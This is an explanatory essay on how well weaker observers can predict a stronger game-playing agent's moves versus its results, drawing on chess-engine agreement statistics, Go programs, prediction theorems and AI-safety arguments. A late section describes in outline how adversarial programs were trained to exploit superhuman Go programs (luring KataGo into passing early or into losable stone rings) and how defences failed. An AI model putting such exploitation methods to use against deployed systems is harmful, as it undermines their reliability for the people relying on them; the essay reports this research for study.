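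In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the AI researcher Shane Legg (2006) uses a similar contrarian to compare predictors with the endless sequences of 0s and 1s they try to predict. A sequence's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and predicts the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

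He proves that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

complexity of p > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. For the proof, take any predictor and build a sequence that always continues with the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every symbol wrong. But the program that generates this sequence is just the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn everything up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Predicting at random does not help, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol that the predictor is less likely to name.

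This is a precise version of the idea that a simple mind can't predict everything a complicated one might do. It applies only to a predictor that must handle *every* sequence up to some complexity. Legg points out that a predictor that always outputs 0 can learn a sequence of any complexity if the complicated part comes first and only zeros follow.

An engine's moves are also easier to learn than one might infer from the theorem. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol, once n is large enough, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. If an engine and its opponent are both programs that take a limited number of steps per move, a record of the engine's moves in 0s and 1s meets this condition, and the predictor would eventually stop making mistakes. It works by trying out all programs up to a certain length, so after 100 symbols it might need about 6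 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. That is far too many for a real observer, but the result shows that a very simple predictor can learn a strong player's moves if it has enough time.

Program length, however, is a poor measure of ability. A short program could play chess perfectly by searching every line to the end, given unlimited time. Legg notes that his proof also works for measures of complexity that count computing time, because reversing an answer takes very little of it. Those versions come closer to what "weaker" means in chess, but they still concern predictors that must learn every sequence of a given difficulty.

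### An observer who can't see enough

In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008), the mathematician Patrizio Frosini defines intelligence relative to an observer. His setting is a cellular automaton that serves as a small universe. The observer can distinguish only a finite number of states of some entity in it and a finite number of states of the entity's environment. Let k be the product of these two numbers.

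Frosini measures the entity's intelligence by how many steps it survives after the observer first sees it. He calls the entity contradictory if the observer sees the same combination of entity and environment twice, but the entity acts differently afterward. The environment is deterministic if the current combination always determines the environment's next visible state.

Frosini's Proposition 14 states that an entity with a finite lifetime in a deterministic environment must be contradictory if its intelligence is greater than k, the number of different combinations the observer can see. An entity that lasts longer than this must repeat a combination. If it were not contradictory, the observer would then see the same sequence repeat forever, and the entity would never disappear, although its lifetime is finite. He concludes that any sufficiently intelligent entity is unpredictable in such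 an environment.

The proof needs only one contradiction, which can be the entity's disappearance. Suppose an observer checks a candle once a minute and can see only whether it is lit. The room never seems to change, so k is 2. If the candle burns for 1,000 minutes, its intelligence is 999. The candle is contradictory because "lit" is usually followed by "lit" but finally by "gone", although someone who always predicted "lit" would be wrong only once.

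Frosini anticipates such objections and replies that one has to choose a suitable model. A chess player's survival, for example, should be measured against opponents' moves, not disease. That is sensible advice, but the proof doesn't depend on it, and the proposition applies to the candle as well as the chess player.

His three computer experiments have the same weakness. In one, a player writes down a sequence of nine ups and downs and wins if it matches the rises and falls in a shuffled deck of ten cards. The best single sequence wins for 50,521 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, or 1.4%. A player who wins for more orders than that must have changed sequence between games, which counts as a contradiction because the observer sees no difference between the games. But a player could change sequence by tossing a coin. In another experiment, simulated investors traded at random, but some of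 them had to do the same thing whenever the price was the same. The best investor in the unrestricted group beat the best in the restricted group in 29 of 50 runs and tied in the rest. None of these investors had more information than any other, so the unrestricted group did better because it could try a greater variety of things.

A chess beginner, by contrast, can see the whole board and may also know everything else that determines a deterministic engine's choice. If the engine always plays the same move in the same position, it is never contradictory in Frosini's sense, but the beginner still can't predict its moves because they can't do the calculation.

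### Which results depend on a gap in ability?

Rice's theorem, computational irreducibility and the complexity of n-by-n chess concern computation in general, so they limit strong observers as well as weak ones. They also apply to systems that are not intelligent. A superintelligence might be unable to predict what a cellular automaton will do, for example, but that would not show that the automaton is more intelligent.

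The other three results do compare the observer with the agent. The time hierarchy theorem compares their computing time, Legg compares their program lengths, and Frosini compares how much the observer can see with how long the agent lasts. Computing time is the closest of these to playing strength, since an engine usually plays better with more time. But the theorem guarantees the observer's failure only against a contrarian.

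The copying argument starts from the fact that the observer gets worse results than this particular agent, which none of these theorems uses. The argument therefore applies to ordinary engines and is already rigorous, although it guarantees only a small number of prediction errors.

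## How often can a weaker observer guess a strong engine's move?

A good tournament player guesses a strong engine's move correctly about half the time. Other programs are right roughly 70 to 80% of the time, but their error rate of 20 to 30% is still far above the maximum of 2.5% over 40 moves that the copying argument guarantees.

### How often people agree with an engine

Most of the measurements come from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who tests chess games for signs of cheating. A player who secretly copies an engine will match its moves suspiciously often, so Regan needs to know how often honest players match them. He mainly measures the share of positions in which a player chose the engine's first-listed move.

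This count also measures how often a weaker player would guess the engine's move correctly, since their best guess is usually the move they would play themselves.

In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan examined 26,450 positions from 497 games between players rated within ten points of 2050, a good amateur level. The players chose the engine Stockfish 7's first choice in 12,388 positions, or 47%, its second choice in 18%, and its third in 9%. In about 6% of positions, they played a move outside the engine's top ten.

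Agreement with the engine rises slowly with skill. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan fitted a straight line to data from players rated 2000 and above. The line rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points, from 47% agreement at 2000 to 59% at 2800, which is world championship level. If extended, it would reach 0% at a rating of about −1000 and 100% at about 5400. Below 2000 the data bend away from the line, perhaps because the ratings had drifted. Data from January 2025 also favoured a straight line, according to seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, but this result is provisional.

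The figures in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) exclude the first eight moves, repeated positions and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead. Players know many openings by heart, so including the first eight moves would probably raise their rate of agreement with an engine.

The positions also come from people's games, while the error rate in the copying argument refers to positions from the engine's own games. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) is closer to the copying argument's setting because it uses 9,489 positions from 84 games between strong programs. It estimates how often players of a given rating would choose the move an analysing engine ranked first. The estimate was 50.0% for players rated 2500, who are typically grandmasters, and 59.5% for players rated 3050, which is beyond any human. For 90 games from a 2013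 computer tournament, the estimates were slightly lower, at 48.0% and 57.1%. These percentages come from a statistical model of how people choose moves, not from grandmasters guessing them, and the analysing engine would not always have made the move that was played.

### Turning an engine's scores into odds

That model goes back to Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. It starts from an engine's score for every legal move and works out how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each one:

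1. Take the difference between each move's score and the best move's score, and shrink it if one side is well ahead, because people make larger errors in lopsided positions. Call the result x.
2. Calculate z = (x/s)^c. The number s is smaller for players who notice small differences between moves, and c is larger for players who rarely make big mistakes.
3. If p₁ is the probability of the best move, give each other move the probability p₁ raised to the power e^z, where e is the constant 2.718….
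4. Choose p₁ so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

In one of Regan's examples, White can retake a pawn with a pawn, a knight or a bishop. For players rated 2050, the model gives the pawn capture a probability of 0.576, then raises that number to a power to get the probability of each of the other two captures. The power is 3.56 for the knight capture, which gives 14.0%, and 4.15 for the bishop capture, which gives 10.2%. The remaining legal moves share the other 18%.

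A database held 155 games with this position, and White retook with the pawn in 151 of them (97%). The model also ranked this move as the most likely, but gave it a probability of only 58%. The model uses only the engine's scores and the player's skill, so it does not account for this being a familiar opening position with a standard reply.

Regan later tried to predict which inferior moves weaker players would prefer. His new version accounted for whether a move looked good early in the engine's search but turned out badly later. Its overall totals fitted the data better, but in another position from the same game, it gave practically no chance to a move that 94 of 911 players had chosen. Regan compares this to timing runners with a box of stopped watches. If someone picks a watch at random for each runner, the recorded times may match the spread of the runners' actual times, even though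 none of the watches was running. Similarly, a forecaster's odds can look calibrated over thousands of moves and still be useless for predicting the next one.

### How often programs agree with each other

Regan reports in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* that the top programs choose the same move only 75 to 80% of the time at his settings. An engine that predicted an equally strong engine's move by choosing its own would therefore be wrong about 20 to 25% of the time, so part of a weaker observer's error rate is not due to being weaker.

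Many of these disagreements probably arise when several moves are about equally good. In a 2014 game in Slovakia, Stockfish 7 ranked a rook move first for Black at every search depth from 10 to 16, then a queen move at depths 18 and 19. At depth 21 it gave both moves the same score but listed the queen move first. Someone who had predicted the rook move would have been wrong, even though the engine rated it just as good. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of notes for one of Regan's seminars, therefore includes a second count that accepts any move with the same score as the engine's first choice. That count is fairer to the player, but it doesn't measure how often an observer can name the engine's move.

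In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a neural network that was weaker than the engine it was predicting, Stockfish 16. They used Stockfish to score moves in positions from 10 million online games, then trained the network to predict the scores. The network estimates a score for each legal move without looking ahead and plays the one with the highest estimate, so its moves are also its guesses at Stockfish's moves.

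On new positions, the largest network chose Stockfish's top move about 69% of the time. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online, but in games between programs it was about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores. For a 400-point lead, the copying argument guarantees only that the error rate over 40 moves is at least 1.3%, far below the network's actual rate of about 31%.

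A much smaller network in the same study matched Stockfish's move about 64% of the time and was rated nearly 300 points below the largest one. Networks that match Stockfish almost equally often can therefore differ greatly in playing strength.

| Who guesses | Whose move | Positions | Hit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players rated about 2050 | Stockfish 7 | People's games, after the opening | 47% | *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* |
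| Players rated 2500 (model estimate) | An analysing engine | Games between engines | 50% | Regan and colleagues |
| Players rated 2800 (fitted line) | An analysing engine | People's games, after the opening | 59% | *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* |
| Neural network without search | Stockfish 16 | Online games | About 69% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Another top engine | A top engine | Not stated | 75–80% | *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* |

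The rows use different positions and engines, so small differences between them mean little.

### Are stronger players easier or harder to predict?

When the observer is a strong engine, stronger players are easier to predict because they play the best move more often, and that is the move the engine predicts. The engine can predict a beginner's mistakes only if it has information about which mistakes beginners tend to make.

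Maia is a family of neural networks trained on human games to predict the move a person would make. Ordinary engines such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, did not learn from human games. *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020) describes how researchers trained nine Maia networks on online games, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. At their best, the networks predicted slightly more than half of the players' moves, while Stockfish predicted only about 40%. Each network did best on players near the level it had learned from. As the players got stronger, the network trained on players rated 1100 predicted their moves less accurately, whereas Stockfish predicted them more accurately.

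A later version, Maia-2 (2024), covers all skill levels with a single network that takes the players' ratings into account. *Making Superhuman AI More Human in Chess* (2023) instead proposes adjusting the output of an existing engine to imitate masters more accurately and predict weaker players better.

Greater skill can therefore make an agent easier or harder to predict, depending on the observer. An improving player becomes easier for a top engine to predict but harder for an observer who expects a beginner's moves. The claim that AI becomes less predictable as it becomes more intelligent fits the second observer better.

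Regan's line also shows that errors grow more slowly than the difference in strength. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, rates Stockfish 16 at 3544. According to the line, a player rated 2800, who is 744 points weaker, disagrees with the engine on 41% of moves. A player rated 2000 is 1,544 points weaker, roughly twice as far behind, but disagrees on only 53%. If errors were proportional to the difference in ability, as Yampolskiy suggested, they would roughly double.

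If we extend the line to Stockfish's own rating, it still gives 29% disagreement, close to the 20 to 25% that Regan found between top engines. This suggests that observers of every strength make a fixed number of errors, mostly over moves of similar value, and that weaker observers make more errors as the difference in strength grows. The comparison is rough because engine and human tournament ratings don't match exactly, and a line fitted to people may not hold for engines.

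### What makes a move easy to guess

Forced moves are the easiest to guess. A position is forcing if only one move avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage, and a good player will usually find that move without an engine's help. Matching an engine on such moves once led to an accusation of cheating against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. An article from the University at Buffalo quotes Regan as saying that Kramnik matched the computer on nearly every move in the second half of one game. Regan explained that Kramnik had no real choice on many of those moves, and that his other moves looked human and included a mistake.

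The kind of game affects how often the same observer guesses correctly. Regan and colleagues also studied tournaments in which people consulted engines but chose the moves themselves. These games were more forcing than games between engines alone. For players rated 2500, the estimated agreement was 54.5% in the advised games and 50.0% in the engines' games. Apparently, the people had steered towards an early crisis, while the engines tended to delay one.

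Familiar openings also make moves easier to predict, as the position with three ways to retake a pawn showed. Two moves later in the same game, Black had many reasonable options, yet players in 683 of 911 recorded games (75%) played the engine's first choice. Regan's older model had predicted about 35%. An observer who knows the usual move can predict it without understanding why it is good, but only while the game follows a known sequence of moves.

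Players' quick moves compare better with an engine's choices than their slow moves do. Regan used such comparisons to rate the quality of individual moves at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. On moves that took them at most 10 seconds, players rated 2000 to 2200 performed at a rating of about 3235, far above any human's. On moves that took them five to ten minutes, they performed at about 1460. At a championship for children under eight, whose average rating was 1596, the corresponding figures were about 2860 and 650, with wide margins of error. The quick moves were better because players answered quickly when the right move was obvious and spent their time on positions they found difficult.

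At the other extreme, some moves look bad until one searches deeply. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) tried to generate positions with such moves by computer. They first required a unique solution, meaning that the best move's estimated chance of winning had to be at least 50 percentage points higher than the second-best move's. They then counted a puzzle as counter-intuitive if a deep search found the solution and a shallow one missed it. Their most important measure was how deep Stockfish had to search before it first settled on the solution. In one example, White leaves both rooks open to capture and then makes a quiet queen move, after which Black cannot stop the attack.

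Only 2.1% of the puzzles from games on Lichess, a free chess site, met the standard. These puzzles have a single clearly best answer, so the figure does not measure how common such moves are in ordinary play. But a weaker observer is especially likely to miss these moves, and by definition they have no good substitute.

### Learning to predict AlphaZero

Observers can also get better at guessing by studying the agent. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not.

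They began by extracting the ideas from AlphaZero's network, which computes a long list of internal numbers for each position. The researchers compared these numbers along the lines AlphaZero preferred with those along lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction, a weighted sum of the numbers, that was consistently higher for the preferred lines. Each direction was a candidate concept, and the positions where it was most relevant served as examples.

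Most candidate concepts failed at least one of two further tests. The first checked whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some examples of the concept. They kept the concept if this version then matched AlphaZero's moves on other examples better than it did after training on unrelated positions. The second test checked whether the concept was new to people. The researchers kept concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

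Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of example positions. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, with the lines it had calculated. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than they had in the original ones.

The study had only four players, too few to measure precisely how much people can learn this way, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style rather than from the particular concepts. Still, the players became better at predicting AlphaZero while remaining far weaker than it, which is consistent with the copying argument.

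The best-known example of an unforeseen move comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts would not normally play so early. Commentators at first thought it might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and people came to regard the move as brilliant.

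One part of AlphaGo was a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players, which it did correctly about 57% of the time. It estimated the chance that a person would play move 37 at about one in 10,000. An observer need not have given AlphaGo the same odds, since AlphaGo was not designed to play like a person. The move is also famous because it was so unusual, so it is little evidence of how often the program surprised people.

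Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given a one-in-10,000 probability of being chosen by a human, and he won that game. Lee lost the match 4–1, so in this case the stronger player failed to predict the weaker one's move.

### When the best moves are already known

A game is solved when the result of perfect play is known, and strongly solved when the best moves from every position are known too. Noughts and crosses is strongly solved and small enough for a person to learn completely, so superhuman play is impossible.

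Checkers, played on an 8-by-8 board, has been solved less completely. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their proof covers enough positions to guarantee a draw from the start, but not every possible position. A program that uses the proof cannot lose, but no person can memorise it, so someone playing without a computer can still be weaker than the program and fail to predict its moves.

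Chess is strongly solved only for positions with few pieces. Databases called endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. An observer with access to a tablebase knows which moves keep a win or a draw, but an observer without one may find these positions as hard as any other complicated position.

Even a complete tablebase does not always show which move an engine will choose. In noughts and crosses, all nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play. Regan notes in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* that in many drawn chess endgames, engines score many different moves as zero. Suppose an engine faces ten such positions in a row, each with three equally good moves, and picks one of the three at random. An observer who knows everything about the endgame would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of predicting all ten choices.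 If the engine instead always took the first suitable move on its list, it would get the same result, but an observer who knew the order of the list would be right every time.

### Predicting a whole game

A respectable hit rate on single moves can still leave almost no chance of predicting an entire game. If h is the hit rate and the guesses are independent, the probability of getting 40 moves right is h⁴⁰. That is about one game in 750 million at a 60% hit rate, and about one in eight at 95%. An observer would need a hit rate of 98.3% to have an even chance of predicting all 40 moves.

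Guesses are not independent, because a difficult position is often followed by another. Regan also treats moves as independent when he calculates the expected number of matches. He considers this close enough for large sets of moves, although he acknowledges that players make plans lasting several moves. An observer with a hit rate of 60% should still average about 24 correct guesses in 40 moves, even if difficult positions cluster together.

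Differences in predictability between games can greatly change the chance of guessing every move in a game, however. If half of an engine's games were simple, with a hit rate of 99%, and the other half were complicated, with a hit rate of 21%, the overall hit rate would still be 60%, but the observer would predict every move in about a third of all games. Real games do not divide so neatly, so the figure of one in 750 million is better read as an illustration than as an estimate.

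These calculations assume that the observer sees the actual position before each guess. Predicting the whole game before it began would be harder, because the observer would also have to predict the opponent's 40 moves. If each guess independently had a 60% chance of being right, the chance of predicting all 80 moves would fall to about one in 560 quadrillion.

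## Why can the result be predicted when the moves cannot?

An observer who has almost no chance of predicting every move of a chess game can still be nearly certain who will win. This is partly because a game has only three possible results, while the number of possible games is astronomical and many of them end in the same result. But a blind guess among three results would be right only about a third of the time, and people who bet on an engine against a beginner are almost always right. They must know something about the engine that helps them predict its results but doesn't help much in predicting its moves.

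### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's passenger in *Belief in Intelligence* doesn't know which way the car will turn at the next junction, but is sure it will reach the airport. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because people usually predict the end of a process by working through its steps. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be in ten years by calculating their motion forward from where they are now. Sometimes a formula lets people skip the steps. If a coin shows heads and is turned over once a minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even. But the same rule gives the answer for 37 minutes, so anyone who can use it to predict the end can also predict the middle.

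The passenger only has to trust the friend's intentions and knowledge of the city to make the forecast, without knowing where the journey starts. The forecast would be the same if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different.

The passenger can predict the arrival largely because the driver keeps correcting course. If roadworks block one street, the driver takes another. Twenty junctions with three choices at each allow about 3.5 billion sequences of turns, and many of them end at the airport. If the driver followed a list of turns without looking at the road, one wrong entry could make them miss the airport, so the passenger would have to check the list to predict where they would end up.

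Chess players also adjust as they go, but their opponents are trying to leave them without good moves. A spectator therefore needs to know which player is better, whereas a passenger only needs to know that the friend drives well enough to reach the airport. Knowing who is better may not be enough, since a player who starts from a bad position can choose every move well and still lose.

### Assuming that the machine plays well

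The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to describe this kind of prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An opponent could try to predict the computer's move from the state of its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance. The design stance is to predict the move from the program, assuming that the machine runs as its makers intended. An opponent who takes the intentional stance also assumes that the program is a good one, and looks for the most rational move for a player trying to win. Dennett thought that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move.

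A weak player often can't find that move, but assuming the computer will play well still helps them predict the result. If its moves are all good, the game will probably go well for it, and the player can conclude this without knowing what the moves will be.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption. Dennett pointed out that one person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. An opponent who discovers a flaw in the program has a reason to switch stances, because they can then predict a mistake that a rational player wouldn't make.

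### RandomBlue

Suppose the observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves at every turn. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. If the observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 40% of the time. The observer's forecast on each turn is the same for both players, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

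Suppose 5% of the observer's probability at each turn falls on moves that lose the game, because the observer can't see that they lose. RandomBlue will play such a move on 5% of its turns, so it will get through 40 moves without a losing blunder only about 13% of the time. Deep Blue might go many games without one. The observer knows that Deep Blue rarely blunders, but can't use this to improve the forecast for a single move without knowing which moves are blunders.

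The observer's probabilities can still be calibrated. Take 100 moves from different positions, each of which the observer gave a 1% chance. If Deep Blue plays one of them, the observer was calibrated on that group. The move Deep Blue plays is likely to be one of the few good ones, whereas RandomBlue is as likely to play a bad one as a good one. The observer should therefore expect a worse result after a 1% move from Deep Blue, but a quicker win after one from RandomBlue.

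How well RandomBlue plays depends on whose probabilities it uses. If Kasparov supplied them, he would give obvious blunders a probability of almost zero, and RandomBlue would beat most people.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not expect different results from the two players. Such a reasoner could go through every possible game, multiply the probabilities of all its moves, and add up the totals for the games that the machine wins:

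P(machine wins) = the sum, over all games it wins, of P(move 1) × P(move 2) × … × P(last move).

Here each probability takes account of the moves already played, and the opponent's moves have the same probabilities in both cases. The calculation therefore uses the same numbers for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, and must give the same forecast. Anyone who forecasts different results for the two has beliefs about the moves that contradict their beliefs about the result.

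Arbital explains that ordinary observers can hold both beliefs because they lack logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one believes. They can't do the calculation, so they have to estimate the result another way, and Deep Blue's record is better evidence than the product of 40 uncertain guesses. Observers with enough computing power to do the calculation could also work out which moves are blunders. They would give those moves zero probability, and RandomBlue would then play as well as Deep Blue.

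### A proof that gives the winner but not the moves

Knowing a result without knowing the moves doesn't always depend on a player's record. In the board game Hex, a short proof shows who wins with perfect play, but it doesn't give the winning moves. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, often 11 by 11. One tries to connect the left and right sides with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the top and bottom. The mathematician John Nash, who invented the game independently of the Danish designer Piet Hein, proved in the late 1940s that the first player can always win. His argument is called strategy-stealing:

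1. Hex cannot end in a draw, because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player. One of the two players must therefore have a strategy that always wins.
2. Suppose the second player has it.
3. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy from there. If that strategy ever called for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player could place another stone anywhere and ignore that one instead.
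4. An extra stone never does any harm in Hex, so the first player would win. But both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy, and the first player must have one.

The proof doesn't give any useful moves, not even the first. Programs have found winning strategies for small boards through enormous searches, but the proof is just as short for a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, where no search could finish. It doesn't carry over to chess, where having to move is sometimes the only reason a player loses, so an extra move can do harm.

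Nash's result applies to perfect players. A beginner who moves first against an expert will still lose, and an observer needs to know how skilled the players are to predict that.

### Does a surprising move mean that the stronger player is winning?

Yudkowsky wrote that the more a stronger player's move surprised him, the more confident he became of losing. Arbital's explanation is that Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If the observer thought move X was best and Deep Blue plays Z instead, then either X is worse than the observer thought or Z is better. If the observer had thought Z was a poor move, Z must have some large advantage the observer missed, since Deep Blue rated it above every other move. The observer should therefore expect a worse result for Deep Blue's opponent than before.

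This assumes that the opponent really is Deep Blue. Suppose instead that an observer playing online is 90% sure of facing an engine and 10% sure of facing a program that picks legal moves at random. In a position with 30 legal moves, the opponent makes a move that the observer gave the engine only a 1% chance of making. The random mover had a 1 in 30 chance of making it, so

P(engine | move) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1/30) ≈ 0.73.

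The observer's confidence that the opponent is an engine should fall from 90% to about 73%, and a second such move would lower it to 45%. With 30 legal moves, a random mover has about a 3.3% chance of making any given one, so a move is evidence for the random mover if the observer gave the engine a smaller chance of making it, and for the engine if the chance was larger.

| Confidence in the engine beforehand | After a move given a 1% chance | After a move given a 30% chance |
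|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

To predict the result of the game, the observer has to weigh this doubt against Arbital's point. A surprising move should raise the observer's estimate of the opponent's chance of winning only if the observer already has strong evidence that the opponent is strong. Suppose the random mover always loses, and the engine wins 95% of the time overall but 97% of the time after it has played a surprising move. After seeing such a move, an observer who was 90% sure of facing the engine should lower the estimate from 86% to 71%, while one who was 99.9% sure should raise it from 94.9% to 96.7%.

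Even when observers have no doubt about the opponent, a surprising move can't change the forecast much. If they knew that every possible move would make them more confident of losing, they should already be more confident. Any increase after surprising moves has to balance a decrease after expected ones. Suppose an observer gives the engine a 90% chance of winning, and surprising moves, which come one time in ten, raise this to 95%. Expected moves must then lower it to 89.4% on average.

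### AlphaGo's strange moves

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, applied this reasoning to AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, writing after the second game. Professionals analysing the first two games had thought that Lee was doing well until the game somehow turned against him. Yudkowsky suggested that they had misread the board. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so the board might have looked balanced to people while Lee's chances steadily shrank.

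Yudkowsky concluded that people should not trust themselves to spot AlphaGo's mistakes, and compared the attempt to looking for an exploitable pattern in share prices by eye. If an expert thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the expert should conclude that they misjudged X or Y. He suggested imagining a time machine that looks into the future and returns a move that leads to a win. A person without a computer should make the same forecast for AlphaGo's next move as for the time machine's. This takes Dennett's intentional stance to its limit, because it makes no allowance for weaknesses in the program.

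AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after playing some strange moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying the loss had at least partly invalidated the essay. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. The "Kasparov Window" was his name for the range of ability in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still understand, exploit and sometimes beat it. He thought this range might be wider than he had assumed. An observer who followed the essay's advice during the fourth game would have mistaken AlphaGo's bad moves for deep ones.

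One of his forecasts was more accurate. Early in the match, he had said that a 3–2 result for either player would surprise him most, because a machine was unlikely to be almost exactly as good as a champion when they played. AlphaGo won 4–1. He also maintained that his argument applied unchanged to chess, since chess programs had passed the flawed stage years earlier.

### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

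Flaws of this kind did not disappear from Go programs as they got stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for them in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from the adversary's moves. This taught it only to beat KataGo, whereas Go programs ordinarily train against themselves and learn to beat players like themselves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

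The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move and the adversary examined only 600, the adversary won 72% of the time.

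The same adversary loses to amateurs. A rating system cannot represent this, because it ranks all players in a single order. Under the Elo formula, a 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. KataGo is far stronger than the best professionals, who are far stronger than amateurs, so the formula would give an amateur almost no chance against the adversary.

The outcome claim is informative if "stronger" means better against opponents in general, but it then gives the wrong result for KataGo and the adversary. One could reply that the adversary is the stronger player when it faces KataGo, however it does against anyone else. That definition would keep the claim true but make it useless for prediction, because the observer could find out who was stronger only by watching them play.

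The attack is compatible with the copying argument. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves, and that access counts as part of the adversary's strength. Human experts also learned to beat KataGo with the ring strategy, without a computer. They could not have predicted most of its moves, but they only had to predict one recurring mistake. An observer can therefore beat a superhuman player while mispredicting nearly all of its moves, if they correctly predict the one that loses the game.

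Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether extra training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already added positions with rings to its training, after which the original adversary never won. But after further training against the new version, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, the adversary won 92% of its games. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of its games against a version with enough search to be superhuman.

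The researchers then alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, beat it 81% of the time. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer did not prevent the ring attacks either.

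People see only minor differences between these attacks and find them about equally easy to defend against. For the defending programs, they were effectively new problems. A forecaster who relied on the final defender's excellent record against known attackers would have badly mispredicted its results against the next one. These experiments used Go programs from 2022 to 2024 and don't show that chess engines have a comparable weakness.

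### Giving the weaker player an extra queen

Chess players have long evened out games between unequal opponents by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used such games to test whether the better player always wins. He put his rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549, which would give him a one in 1.3 million chance of winning a normal game. When Stockfish played without its queen, he lost only one game out of ten. He avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could, because an extra queen matters more when few other pieces remain.

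He won about half his games when Stockfish started without two bishops. When it started without a rook, which is usually counted as worth only one point less than two bishops, he lost about 20 games before his first draw and played about 30 more before his first win. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so he was effectively playing the opening on equal terms.

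titotal ran the experiment in response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, who can't expect to win however the game unfolds. The experiment shows that the comparison holds only if the two sides start with roughly equal resources. titotal acknowledges that it is very little evidence of how large an advantage people would need outside chess.

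A forecaster who concluded from these games that an extra queen is enough for an amateur to win would soon have been wrong again. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, so it has no reason to set a trap that only a weak player would fall into. Volunteers connected with the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero built versions of it that specialise in playing with missing pieces. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that these versions learned from a model of human play and win by exploiting people's weaknesses, and compares playing one of them to playing chess while tired.

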